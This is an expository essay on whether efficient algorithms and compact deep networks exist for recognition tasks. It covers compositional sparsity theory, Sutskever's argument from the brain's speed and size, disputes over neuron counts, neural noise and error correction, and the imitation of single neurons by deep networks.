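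Photographs and sounds consist of quantities, so a result for bits doesn't immediately apply to them. Tomaso Poggio of MIT and several colleagues have developed a version that does. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it is a combination of smaller functions, called constituents, whose number is at most polynomial in d and which each take at most some constant number of inputs, however large d becomes. Multiplying many numbers in pairs is an example, because each constituent multiplies only two numbers.

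Every function with an efficient algorithm is compositionally sparse if its inputs are bits. If its inputs are quantities, the same is true as long as its output doesn't change too steeply. Danhofer and colleagues prove the result for bits by unrolling the algorithm into a circuit. They replace any gate that has more than two inputs with a tree of two-input gates. For example, an AND of twelve inputs becomes eleven ANDs of two. The gates of the resulting circuit are the constituents.

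For functions of quantities, the theory gives the size of a deep network whose connections match the way the constituents fit together:

N ≈ s × ε^(−k/r)

- N is the number of parameters that training can adjust.
- s is the number of constituents.
- k is the largest number of inputs that any constituent takes.
- r is the number of derivatives of each constituent that stay within fixed limits, a measure of smoothness.
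- ε is the error allowed.

The formula omits a constant factor. Poggio and Fraser state it as a sum in which each constituent has its own number of inputs and its own smoothness. Each constituent needs as many units as any other smooth function of k variables, and the network has s constituents, so d affects the size only through s and no longer appears in the exponent.

A function that combines 784 variables in pairs, such as their product, has 783 constituents with two inputs each. If r is 1 and ε is 0.01, the formula gives 783 × 10,000, or about 7.8 million parameters. The corresponding figure for an unstructured function is 10¹⁵⁶⁸.

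The constant factor can be large, though, because errors accumulate from one level to the next. Poggio gives a bound that depends on how steep the constituents are. Suppose each one can double an error in its inputs and adds a small error of its own. After the ten levels needed to combine 784 variables in pairs, the final error can be 1,023 times the error of one constituent. To keep the final error below 0.01, each constituent must be accurate to about 0.00001, and the estimate rises from 7.8 million parameters to about 8 × 10¹². After fifty levels, the final error could be about 10¹⁵ times the error of one constituent. Errors don't accumulate this way in threshold circuits, because every unit outputs exactly 0 or 1.

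For tasks on bits, compositional sparsity adds little to the older theorem about circuits. A circuit of polynomially many two-input gates fits the definition, so calling a task compositionally sparse means that a small circuit can compute it. Danhofer and colleagues conclude that the property is very likely present in all current learning problems, but this follows only if those problems have efficient algorithms.

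### Do recognition and language have efficient algorithms?

The theorem requires only that an efficient algorithm exists, whether or not anyone knows it. It could therefore apply to a task like recognising a friend's face, for which nobody has written down a reliable step-by-step procedure.

In the comments under Sutskever's essay, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that its reasons for the success of deep networks would apply just as well to kernel machines, a family of methods that includes support vector machines. Sutskever replied that a kernel machine of reasonable size is nearly the same as a shallow network and can't carry out computations of many steps. Bengio thought the more important reason was in the data. A photograph of a person, he wrote, results from almost independent factors, such as gender, age, hair colour and whether the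 person wears glasses. A network can learn to detect each factor without being trained on every combination of the others. Thirty yes-or-no factors have about a billion combinations, but the network needs to learn only thirty detectors.

Sutskever agreed that hidden factors were part of the explanation but doubted they were all of it. Bengio's argument explains why combining detectors takes few units, but it doesn't show that each detector can be small. Whether someone wears glasses is a yes-or-no factor, yet a detector has to compute it from perhaps a million pixels. Bengio acknowledged that extracting such factors takes depth, and that no method works for every function.

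Sutskever offered two conjectures. The first was that if recognition problems had no efficient solution, humans and animals wouldn't be solving them. The second was that something about physics, and possibly evolution, tends to produce problems that efficient algorithms can solve. He called this "idle speculation". The first is more convincing, because a brain that performs a task is a physical example of a solution. But it covers only tasks that people or animals can already do, and how convincing it is depends on how much computation a brain carries out.

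Lin and colleagues developed the argument from physics in much more detail. Specifying an arbitrary function of a picture with a million pixels, each with 256 possible values, would take 256^1,000,000 numbers. Neural networks manage with closer to 256 × 1,000,000, which Lin and colleagues call a "swindle". They argue that this works because the laws of physics produce only a tiny fraction of all imaginable data sets, and neural networks happen to suit that same fraction.

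To name the animal in a photograph, a network needs the probability of each animal given the pixels. Bayes' theorem gives this in terms of the probability of the pixels given each animal. Lin and colleagues take the negative logarithm of this second probability, and physicists would call that logarithm an energy. If a network can compute this energy for every animal, its last layer only has to adjust for how common each animal is and turn the results into probabilities.

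Energies in physics are often simple polynomials. A general polynomial of degree two in a million pixels has about 5 × 10¹¹ coefficients. If only neighbouring pixels affect each other, it needs only about six million. If the same rule also applies everywhere, only a handful of those coefficients are different, and a convolutional network can reuse them at every position.

But simple laws don't guarantee that recognition is easy. We can use optics to predict the pixels in a photo of a cat from its exact pose, its fur and the lighting. But the probability of those pixels given only the word "cat" is a sum over all possible poses, coats and lighting conditions, and a sum of many simple terms may not be simple. A process can also be easy to run forwards and hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but no known algorithm for ordinary computers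 can recover the primes from their product in a practical amount of time.

Poggio and his colleagues point to the structure of images and sentences. Poggio and Fraser describe a car detector that finds edges in small patches of an image, then combines edges into corners and corners into larger shapes. They conjecture that the next word in a sentence usually depends on a few of the words before it. To complete "The red apple fell from the", a model mainly needs "apple", "fell" and "from". *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016), an earlier review by Poggio's group, also only conjectures that standard image-labelling tasks have this structure.

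Danhofer and colleagues cite some direct evidence from inside a trained network. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first formed an internal representation of Texas and then used it to arrive at Austin. In this case, at least, the network combined two simple steps instead of looking up a memorised answer to the whole question.

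*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) is more sceptical. It quotes proponents of the physical and neuroscientific explanations, who admit that their arguments "are not (yet) rigorous". It also gives a counterexample, the path of a mass under the gravity of several others, which it says is not the result of a few functions with a few inputs each.

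This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the definition allows polynomially many constituents. The gravitational pull on each mass is the sum of the pulls from the others, and each of those depends on only two masses. A program that simulates 100 masses in small time steps has to calculate the pulls between 4,950 pairs at each step. The main difficulty is simulating long periods, because tiny errors in the starting positions can grow exponentially and the calculation then needs more and more digits and steps.

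Danhofer and colleagues discuss another possible explanation besides compositional sparsity, which is that real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the data have variables. If photographs of a face vary in only k independent ways, a network could convert the pixels into k coordinates and then compute a function of those. This helps only if k is very small or the function is very smooth. With k = 20, r = 1 and an error of 0.1, the second stage could still need about 10²⁰ parameters. Converting the pixels to coordinates may also need many parameters, and no known method reliably finds a conversion that preserves distances for complex data.

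Trained networks now provide stronger evidence than any of these arguments. Running a network is an efficient algorithm, so if a network recognises faces well, an efficient algorithm exists for pictures of that size at that level of accuracy. But we can't tell from one successful network how fast the necessary size grows as the task gets harder.

Even a proof that the growth is polynomial would not determine the exponent. Poggio and Fraser allow the number of constituents to be any polynomial in d. For a picture with a million pixels, a number proportional to d³ would be about 10¹⁸, and storing that many constituents at four bytes each would take four billion gigabytes.

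## What does the size of the brain show?

The brain is a more direct guide to the size that recognition needs. Sutskever's argument from its speed and size runs as follows:

1. People can recognise an object in about 0.1 seconds.
2. A neuron, one of the brain's signalling cells, fires an electrical pulse at most about 100 times a second.
3. So recognition takes at most about ten successive steps.
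4. The brain has a finite number of neurons, about 86 billion.
5. An artificial unit can do roughly as much as a neuron.
6. So a network of about ten layers and roughly the size of a brain can recognise objects, if its weights are right.

By the same reasoning, Sutskever thought that if even one person in the world could do a very complex task in a fraction of a second, that would be convincing evidence that a large network could do it too. But he admitted that real neurons might be much more or much less powerful than artificial ones, and he called his conclusion a plausible hypothesis, not a scientific fact.

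### Ten steps in a tenth of a second

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard of the University of Rochester pointed out in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982) that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, while people carry out complex behaviour in a few hundred milliseconds, so the whole behaviour must take fewer than about a hundred steps. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues called this the "hundred-step-rule" in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987). Their examples were naming a picture and deciding whether a sound is an English noun, which each take people about half a second. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general.

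Sutskever's version allows less time and assumes slower steps, which reduces the number of steps from a hundred to ten. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, an early report on talks by Sutskever and his Google colleague Jeff Dean, describes the neuroscience behind it as loose. Ten was also a convenient number, since the report mentions that both men alluded to "recipes" for training networks of ten layers.

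Course slides from the University of Toronto call the argument "The Deep Learning Hypothesis". Sutskever (2024) returned to it under the same name in *Ilya Sutskever full talk at NeurIPS 2024 Vancouver*, which looked back on a decade of research. This time he began with the weakest assumption, that artificial and biological neurons are similar enough. He argued that anyone who believes this, and that biological neurons are slow, should also believe that a ten-layer network can do whatever a person can do in a fraction of a second. He chose such short tasks, he explained, because ten layers were what researchers knew how to train at the time. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the talk for treating the two kinds of neuron as equivalent, which its author finds incredibly simplistic.

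The best-known measurement of recognition speed comes from Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*. They flashed photographs that their subjects had never seen, each for 20 milliseconds. The subjects had to respond only if a photograph contained an animal. They were right 94% of the time, and their median reaction time was 445 milliseconds.

Reaction time includes the time it takes to move a hand, so the researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The signals for photographs with and without animals began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. In a later experiment, people moved their eyes towards a picture of an animal in as little as 120 milliseconds. A review by VanRullen gives delays of 150 to 170 milliseconds for human brain signals, and 100 milliseconds or less for the neurons in a monkey's brain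 that respond to particular objects.

So a tenth of a second is a little short for people. At 10 milliseconds per step, 150 milliseconds is enough for fifteen steps. The length of a step is less certain, because it depends on how soon a neuron can react to the neurons that feed it, not on its highest firing rate. A web page of the University of Hong Kong's philosophy department suggests that a neuron can change state between 100 and 1,000 times a second. At 1,000 changes a second, 150 milliseconds would be enough for 150 steps.

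For vision, however, 10 milliseconds per step is a reasonable estimate. Simon Thorpe and Michel Imbert argued in 1989 that a signal passes through about ten connections between a monkey's eye and the part of its brain that responds to faces, and it arrives there after about 100 milliseconds. Each stage also needs very little time to pass on its result. In recordings from macaques, 20 milliseconds of a neuron's firing contained on average 59% as much information about which face the animal was seeing as half a second of firing did. A neuron firing 100 times a second would produce only two pulses in 20 milliseconds.

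Practice doesn't seem to reduce the number of steps. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks. Afterwards, the participants processed the familiar photographs no faster than new ones.

Another objection on the Hong Kong page is that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Pressing "print" is one step for the user but many for the computer. In the brain, one step can involve billions of neurons working at once. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* suggests that a single neuron works like a network of five to eight layers, in which case ten brain steps would correspond to 50 to 80 artificial layers. The brain also has no known clock that makes all the neurons of one stage finish before the next stage starts. Ten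 is therefore a rough estimate of the longest chain of neurons that can act in the time available. Even if it is wrong by a factor of ten or more, recognition still takes few steps compared with the millions in an old AI program.

### Feedback

Thorpe and his colleagues argued that 150 milliseconds is so short that the signal must travel essentially in one direction, from the eye through successive visual areas. But the brain also has many connections that run backwards, from later areas to earlier ones, and later experiments have found that some objects can't be recognised reliably without them.

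In a 2019 study in *Nature Neuroscience*, Kohitij Kar, James DiCarlo and their colleagues at MIT compared two sets of images. Monkeys and people recognised the objects in both sets well, but a standard forward-only artificial network often got one set wrong. The researchers recorded from neurons in the last stage of the monkeys' visual pathway. For the set that the network often got wrong, the object could be identified from the neurons' activity about 30 milliseconds later than for the other set. Kar and DiCarlo reported in 2021 that temporarily silencing a region at the front of the monkeys' brains made this late activity less informative and recognition worse.

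These results are evidence against a network with one layer for each visual area. They weaken the argument from time much less, because a neuron in a loop still needs about 10 milliseconds to respond. If the brain updates all its neurons fifteen times in 150 milliseconds, a forward network can reproduce this with fifteen layers, each a copy of the whole brain that takes its input from the copy before. That makes about 1.3 trillion units, fifteen times the number of neurons. All the copies can share one set of weights, so the number of parameters doesn't increase. An extra 30 milliseconds adds three copies.

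Kar and his colleagues similarly found that very deep artificial forward networks, and shallower ones with loops, predicted the monkeys' late activity better than ordinary forward networks did. Ten layers may therefore be too few for difficult images, but the number of layers needed to replace loops grows only in proportion to the time the loops run.

### Counting neurons and synapses

For decades, textbooks said the human brain has 100 billion neurons, a figure no study supported. Goriely (2024) recounts in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that published estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981 before the literature settled on 100 billion around 1991.

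Neurons are hard to count because they are packed much more densely in some parts of the brain than in others, so a count from a few thin slices can't be scaled up reliably. In 2005, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent solved this with the isotropic fractionator, a method that turns brain tissue into a soup. Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026) describes the procedure. A detergent dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole, and mixing spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid. One stain makes every nucleus visible under a microscope, and a second marks only those of neurons. The researchers count the nuclei in a few tiny samples and scale the count up to the full volume of the soup.

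In a 2009 study, Frederico Azevedo and colleagues used this method on the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 and found an average of 86.1 billion neurons. Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, worked out from the published statistics that the four counts must have been about 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the true average in men runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67.3 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion, which barely touches the interval for men. Goriely considered age, sex, brain weight and undetected errors in the method, found no convincing explanation for the gap, and concluded that we don't know how many neurons a human brain has.

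Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure. Christopher von Bartheld, another specialist in cell counting, agreed with Goriely in a separate reply that no single number fits every brain, because brains differ with sex, age and life history, but he thought rough estimates were still worth having. Goriely also pointed out that the stain for neurons misses some types. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* acknowledges this but treats the missing types as too rare to affect totals much. Goriely's criticism of the average is sound, because a sample of nine brains is too small to determine it to within a few billion neurons.

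The dispute over the number of neurons in the brain hardly matters to the question of exponential growth. A memorising network of 86 billion units could handle black-and-white pictures of at most 36 pixels, or 6 by 6. With 61 billion units the limit is 35 pixels, and with 99 billion it is still 36. For pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, even the smallest network for a typical rule needs 4 × 10¹¹⁶ units, far more than the number of neurons in any brain.

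Synapses, the junctions through which neurons influence each other, may be a fairer comparison because they correspond roughly to a network's weights. Researchers count them in small samples under an electron microscope and scale up. Bente Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated in 2003 that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 150 trillion synapses. In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex that contained some 150 million. The cortex has a volume of roughly 500,000 cubic millimetres, so at that density it would have about 75 trillion, half of Pakkenberg's figure. Estimates for the whole brain usually fall between 100 trillion and a quadrillion. Even if each of a quadrillion synapses stored the answer for one picture, the brain could cover every possible picture only up to 49 pixels, or 7 by 7.

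### Why a brain can't be a table of answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that only looks up stored answers. Its memory holds every sensible conversation up to a fixed length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. Block used the example to argue that behaving intelligently isn't enough to make a machine intelligent.

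Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, answered in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that such a machine would fit in the universe only if the conversations were very short. By Claude Shannon's estimate, English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with each character. With one text stored on each of the universe's 10⁸⁰ atoms, the machine would run out of room at about 265 characters, or about 45 words. Anyone who can keep up a longer conversation must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up answers.

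Scott Aaronson argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that some program could in principle converse like a person, because a lookup table exists for any conversation of limited length. A sensible objection therefore has to concern the program's size or speed, so the difference between polynomial and exponential growth matters to the philosophical question too.

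By the same reasoning, a brain can't store an answer for everything it might see, but it could have a neuron for everything it has seen. A person who moves their eyes three times a second for sixteen hours a day takes in about 5 billion glimpses in eighty years, far fewer than the brain's 86 billion neurons. But Thorpe's subjects recognised animals in photographs they had never seen, and Fabre-Thorpe's were just as fast with new photographs as with familiar ones. To recognise animals in new photographs from stored glimpses, a brain would have to judge which glimpses each photograph resembles despite changes in position, lighting and background, which is most of what recognition involves.

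### One brain is one point on a curve

Ruling out a lookup table eliminates only one way of doing the task, so it doesn't tell us how fast the best network has to grow as the task gets harder. Sutskever's remark that the brain "isn't exponentially large" doesn't settle this either, because we can't get a growth rate from the size of a single brain.

The size of the human brain fits polynomial and exponential growth equally well. If N is the number of signals that reach the brain from one eye, about a million, then N^1.82 and 1.000025^N both come to roughly 86 billion, the number of neurons in the brain. If N doubled, the first formula would give about 300 billion and the second several times 10²¹.

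The brain does provide an upper bound on network size at one level of difficulty, and this bound can rule out even designs that grow only polynomially. Feldman and colleagues used it to reject designs for vision that need N² units for N inputs, such as one with a separate unit for each line that could join two points on the retina. With a million inputs, that is a trillion units, more than ten times the number of neurons in the brain. The bound is probably stricter for object recognition, because only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebral cortex. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps coordinate movement.

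The tasks that people do at a glance are also a biased sample. An animal has to feed and carry its brain, so a skill that needed 10³⁰ neurons would never have evolved. Brain-sized machines are therefore bound to be enough for the skills that brains have. This weakens the step from those skills to "a very wide variety of problems", though not Sutskever's claim about the skills themselves. For example, the brain gives no bound on the size of the network needed to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, because nobody can do that at a glance.

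If people can't do a task at a glance, that isn't a sign that it needs a large network either. People can see at once how many dots are on a page if there are up to about four, but they have to count or guess if there are more. They also can't tell at a glance whether a picture has an odd number of black pixels, though a small network can.

### Comparing brains of different sizes

A rate of growth requires several points, and different species seem to offer them:

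| Animal | Neurons | Source of the number | A documented ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | about 139,000 | A map of every neuron in one brain | Learns to avoid a smell paired with a shock |
| Honeybee | just under 1 million | Microscope counts | Learns to pick out a photograph of a particular human face |
| Mouse | about 71 million | Isotropic fractionator | Finds the one rewarded end point out of 64 in a maze after about ten rewards |
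| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | Estimate from the size of its brain | Remembers where numerals were after seeing them for a fifth of a second |
| Human | about 86 billion | Isotropic fractionator | Uses language and mathematics |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, which is only nineteen doublings. If each additional pixel or object to tell apart doubled the number of neurons an animal needed, a person could handle only nineteen more pixels or objects than a fly can. But a human eye sends the brain hundreds of times as many signals as a fly's eye has facets. Vision in general therefore cannot require growth that steep, which makes the comparison between species a stronger argument than the one from a single brain.

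Brain size still can't distinguish polynomial growth from slow exponential growth, because nobody has a scale of difficulty for the abilities in the table. Even tasks with the same name differ. In face recognition, the honeybees that Adrian Dyer and colleagues trained in 2005 chose between a few photographs, while people know thousands of faces and recognise them from different angles, at different ages and in poor light. We have no way to measure how much harder the human task is.

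An animal with fewer neurons can do some tasks as well as one with more, or better. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007 that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu remembered the positions of briefly flashed numerals better than university students did. Critics replied that people who practised as much could match him, but even then a brain with a third of the neurons would be doing equally well. Much of what separates people from chimpanzees also depends on language and schooling, which change what a brain has learned without adding neurons.

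The number of neurons is also a poor measure of how much machinery a task uses. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly 98% of them are in its cerebellum. Brain size is an even worse measure. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* compared eight carnivores and found more neurons in the cortex of a dog than in that of a brown bear, whose brain is much larger. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* describes a highly folded cortex with few neurons in pigs, deer, giraffes and their relatives. Neuron counts vary among people too. The nine people in the studies that Goriely compared had between 62 and 95 billion neurons, and none had cognitive impairment.

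In his 2024 talk, Sutskever showed a graph of brain mass against body mass on which humans and their extinct relatives follow a steeper line than other mammals. The steeper line suggests that their brains evolved to scale up in a different way, but neither axis measures what the animals can do.

Breeding experiments avoid some of these problems because they compare animals of the same species. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* reports on guppies that researchers had bred for large or small brains. The two groups differed by more than 15% in brain mass relative to body size, and the larger brains had more neurons. Earlier tests had found that the fish with larger brains did better at some learning tasks. This is good evidence that additional neurons can help. But over a difference this small, polynomial and exponential curves are both almost straight lines, so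 the experiment can't show whether the number of neurons has to grow polynomially or exponentially with the difficulty of the task.

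## How many artificial units is one noisy neuron worth?

The argument from the brain treats a neuron and an artificial unit as roughly equal. Sutskever wrote that if neurons are noisy, the brain may need many of them for an operation that one artificial unit carries out exactly. An artificial network could then match the brain with far fewer units than the brain has neurons. Some neuroscientists have argued the opposite, that a single neuron does the work of a whole network.

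### How noisy neurons are

A neuron signals with electrical pulses, or spikes, that are all nearly the same size, so it can signal a quantity only through the number and timing of its spikes. The number of spikes varies even when the input stays the same. In 1983, David Tolhurst, Anthony Movshon and Andrew Dean repeatedly showed the same patterns to cats and monkeys while recording from neurons in the visual cortex, and found that the variance of the spike count was roughly equal to its average, or somewhat larger. If a neuron fires ten spikes on average in a tenth of a second, a variance of ten means a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 spikes, so the count is typically off by about 32%.

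Much of this noise comes from the synapses. *Multi-layer network utilizing rewarded spike time dependent plasticity to learn a foraging task* calls synaptic noise the largest source of noise in biological networks. Christina Allen and Charles Stevens reported in 1994 that at individual synapses in slices of hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, more than half of the arriving spikes produced no response in the receiving neuron. The mechanism that generates spikes is much more reliable. When Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into a rat neuron in 1995, its spike times matched to within about a millisecond.

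### The cost of averaging

The simplest remedy for noise is to average the signals of many neurons that represent the same quantity. In *A Model for Fast Analog Computation Based on Unreliable Synapses*, Maass and Natschläger studied networks in which the combined firing of a pool of neurons represents each quantity. Sutskever's argument requires this arrangement, because the whole pool acts as one artificial unit.

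The accuracy of the average depends on whether the neurons' errors are independent. If each neuron fires m spikes on average, with a variance of m, and the errors of any two neurons have a correlation of ρ, the average of N neurons has a typical error of

√((ρ + (1 − ρ)/N) / m)

as a fraction of the true value. For m = 10, this gives:

| Neurons in the pool | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.1 |
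|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 10.0% |

Averaging 100 neurons with independent errors reduces the error to about 3%, which is enough to distinguish roughly 32 levels, or five bits. Each further bit takes four times as many neurons. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the error can't fall below 10% however many neurons are pooled, because averaging can't remove an error that all the neurons share. Ten neurons then provide most of the benefit of 100.

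Measurements of this correlation differ. Ehud Zohary, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome found an average of about 0.12 between neighbouring neurons in a part of the monkey brain that responds to motion. In 2010, Alexander Ecker and colleagues reported values near 0.01 in a different visual area and suggested that earlier studies had overestimated the correlation.

In the example, each neuron also has a tenth of a second, but each of the ten steps in recognition has only 10 milliseconds, enough for one spike. By the same formula, a 3% error then requires 1,000 independent neurons instead of 100.

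However, the brain may not need duplicates. A cortical neuron adds up signals from thousands of others. If 1,000 of them carry different information but all push the neuron towards firing, their independent errors largely cancel in the sum, and the total is accurate to about 1% even if each input is off by 32%. The 1,000 neurons can then each do a different job. The noise measurements alone therefore don't support the example of 100 neurons per unit, which is a guess about how the brain is organised.

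### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

Averaging out noise takes many copies when a quantity has to be very precise, but a signal that is only ever 0 or 1 can be protected with fewer. John von Neumann worked out how to protect such signals in 1952. As *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) describes his scheme, the circuit runs several copies of the computation in parallel, and majority gates output the value that most of the copies agree on.

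Suppose each copy of a signal is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is then wrong 2.8% of the time with three copies, 0.86% with five and 0.27% with seven. Each additional pair of copies cuts the error to about a third. A circuit with a thousand times as many gates has a thousand times as many places to fail, but about thirteen more copies of each signal are enough to make up for it.

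The majority gates can also fail, so a circuit has to keep correcting errors, and its final output is never more reliable than its last gate. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) gives the required increase in circuit size as a factor proportional to log(N/ε), where N is the number of gates in the noise-free circuit and ε is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. Von Neumann argued for this figure, and Roland Dobrushin and Sergei Ortyukov later proved it. For 86 billion gates and a 1% chance of error, log₂(N/ε) is about 43, and doubling the number of gates raises it only to 44. But the constant of proportionality can be large. Von Neumann's own examples needed thousands of wires to carry one signal.

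Nicholas Pippenger proved in the 1980s that noise also limits what formulas can do. Formulas are circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. According to *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (2010), a formula can't compute reliably if its gates fail more often than a certain rate, which is strictly below one half. A reliable noisy formula also needs more layers than a noise-free one. *Energy-Reliability Limits in Nanoscale Feedforward Neural Networks and Formulas* (2016) explains the method behind the proof. It fixes all the inputs except one, so that the answer depends only on that input, and then tracks the information about it through the circuit. Each noisy gate loses some of this information, so a signal that passes through many gates has to travel along many routes to survive.

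Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller found that the highest tolerable failure rate for gates with three inputs is one in six. Synapses fail far more often, but the limit rises towards one half as the number of inputs grows, and a neuron has thousands of synapses. If the brain uses some of its ten or fifteen steps to correct errors, a network of exact units might need fewer layers than the brain needs steps.

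For some tasks, the logarithmic factor is unavoidable. Computing the parity of n bits takes about n gates without noise, but Pippenger and two colleagues proved in 1991 that it takes on the order of n log n noisy gates. Still, this factor doesn't make polynomial growth exponential, since a circuit of n³ gates grows only to about n³ log n.

### Variation that carries information

Some of what looks like noise in a single neuron has a cause that researchers can find by recording from thousands of neurons at once. In 2019, Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues reported recordings from more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. Much of the activity unrelated to the picture a mouse was shown was related to the mouse's behaviour, such as running or moving its whiskers. The neurons represented the picture and the behaviour in different patterns of activity, so the two signals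 did not have to interfere.

In 2021, members of the same group recorded from up to 50,000 neurons while mice looked at striped patterns. A computer could use the neurons' activity to distinguish patterns whose angles differed by about a third of a degree, which is almost 100 times finer than the differences mice can detect in behavioural tests. Any limit set by correlated noise was evidently far below the smallest difference the mice could detect.

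One reason is that subtraction can cancel shared noise. Suppose half of a group of neurons fire more when a stripe turns clockwise and the other half fire less. If something unrelated makes all of them fire more by the same amount, the difference between the two halves stays the same. The 10% floor in the table applies to neurons that all signal the same thing and are averaged. Correlated noise limits the accuracy of the best method only if it closely resembles the change in firing that the brain is trying to detect.

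Neurons can also coordinate their firing so that each corrects the errors of the others. *Learning to represent signals spike by spike* compared a network trained to do this with neurons that fired at the same average rates but at random times. The trained network represented the signal more accurately, even though any one of its neurons could look as if it fired randomly. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* tested a similar network with strong synaptic noise and found that its estimate after half a second was only 15% worse than the best possible. Recognition takes much less than half a second, so this result is weaker evidence about judgements made at a glance.

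If neurons cooperate in these ways, the brain wastes fewer of them on repetition than Sutskever assumes. Some noise may even be useful. The foraging model in *Multi-layer network utilizing rewarded spike time dependent plasticity* could not learn without random variation at its synapses, which occasionally caused a movement that led to food. The network then learned to repeat that movement.

### More neurons can make learning worse

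A brain can't keep adding neurons to make up for noise, because every new synapse adds more. In *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change*, Raman and O'Leary point out that connections in many brain circuits change substantially over hours to days, and that most of this change happens even when the animal isn't learning. In *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, Raman, Rotondo and O'Leary (2019) showed that, because of such fluctuations, a circuit has a best size for learning a particular task, beyond which additional neurons and synapses make it learn worse.

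Raman and O'Leary (2018) illustrate this with simulations in an earlier version of the paper. A "teacher" network with random weights defined the task, and "student" networks of different sizes learned to reproduce its outputs. Every student was large enough to reproduce them perfectly, and all learned by the same imperfect rule. When their synapses were stable, the larger students learned faster and ended up more accurate. When each synapse also fluctuated slightly at random, independently of the others, accuracy improved with size up to a point and then got worse.

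To explain this, the analysis divides the changes in a network's weights into three parts. The squared size of the total change, per unit of time squared, is

γ₁² + γ₂² + γ₃²N/T

- γ₁ is the part that improves performance on the task.
- γ₂ is the part due to mistakes in the learning rule and to other things the network is learning.
- γ₃ is the strength of the random fluctuation in each synapse.
- N is the number of synapses.
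- T is the time between one piece of feedback and the next.

Only the last term grows with N. In a larger network, the mistakes in γ₂ spread over more synapses and do less harm, which is why adding stable synapses helps. But each new synapse adds its own fluctuations, so these don't spread out in the same way. For a simple linear network, the approximate formula for the best number of synapses implies that doubling the strength of the fluctuations cuts that number to a quarter. As the fluctuations approach zero, the best number grows without limit.

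These results suggest another reason why a brain might contain more neurons than a task requires. Up to an optimal size, adding seemingly redundant neurons and synapses makes learning faster and more precise. An artificial network that already had the right weights could perform the task without them. A brain's size may therefore partly reflect how hard a task is to learn, and exceed the size of the smallest network that can do it.

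### Imitating one neuron with a network

The estimates in the other direction come from trying to imitate a neuron. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) started from a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron in a rat's cortex. The simulation included the shape of the neuron's dendrites (the branches that receive signals from other neurons) and the electrical behaviour of each part. They fed random spikes into the simulated neuron, then trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and output spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the same input.

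As a check, they first imitated a standard simplified neuron that only adds up its recent inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold, and one hidden unit was enough. Every fully connected network they tried failed to imitate the detailed neuron. A good match required a network of seven layers with 128 channels each, where a channel applies the same weights at every moment in time. Given one millisecond when the neuron fired and one when it didn't, this network assigned the higher probability of firing to the millisecond when it fired about 99% of the time.

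Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapses that pass more current when the surrounding part of the dendrite is already active. They let neighbouring synapses amplify each other's effects, which last for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units matched the neuron about equally well. A single branch with nine synapses needed only four hidden units, even with NMDA receptors.

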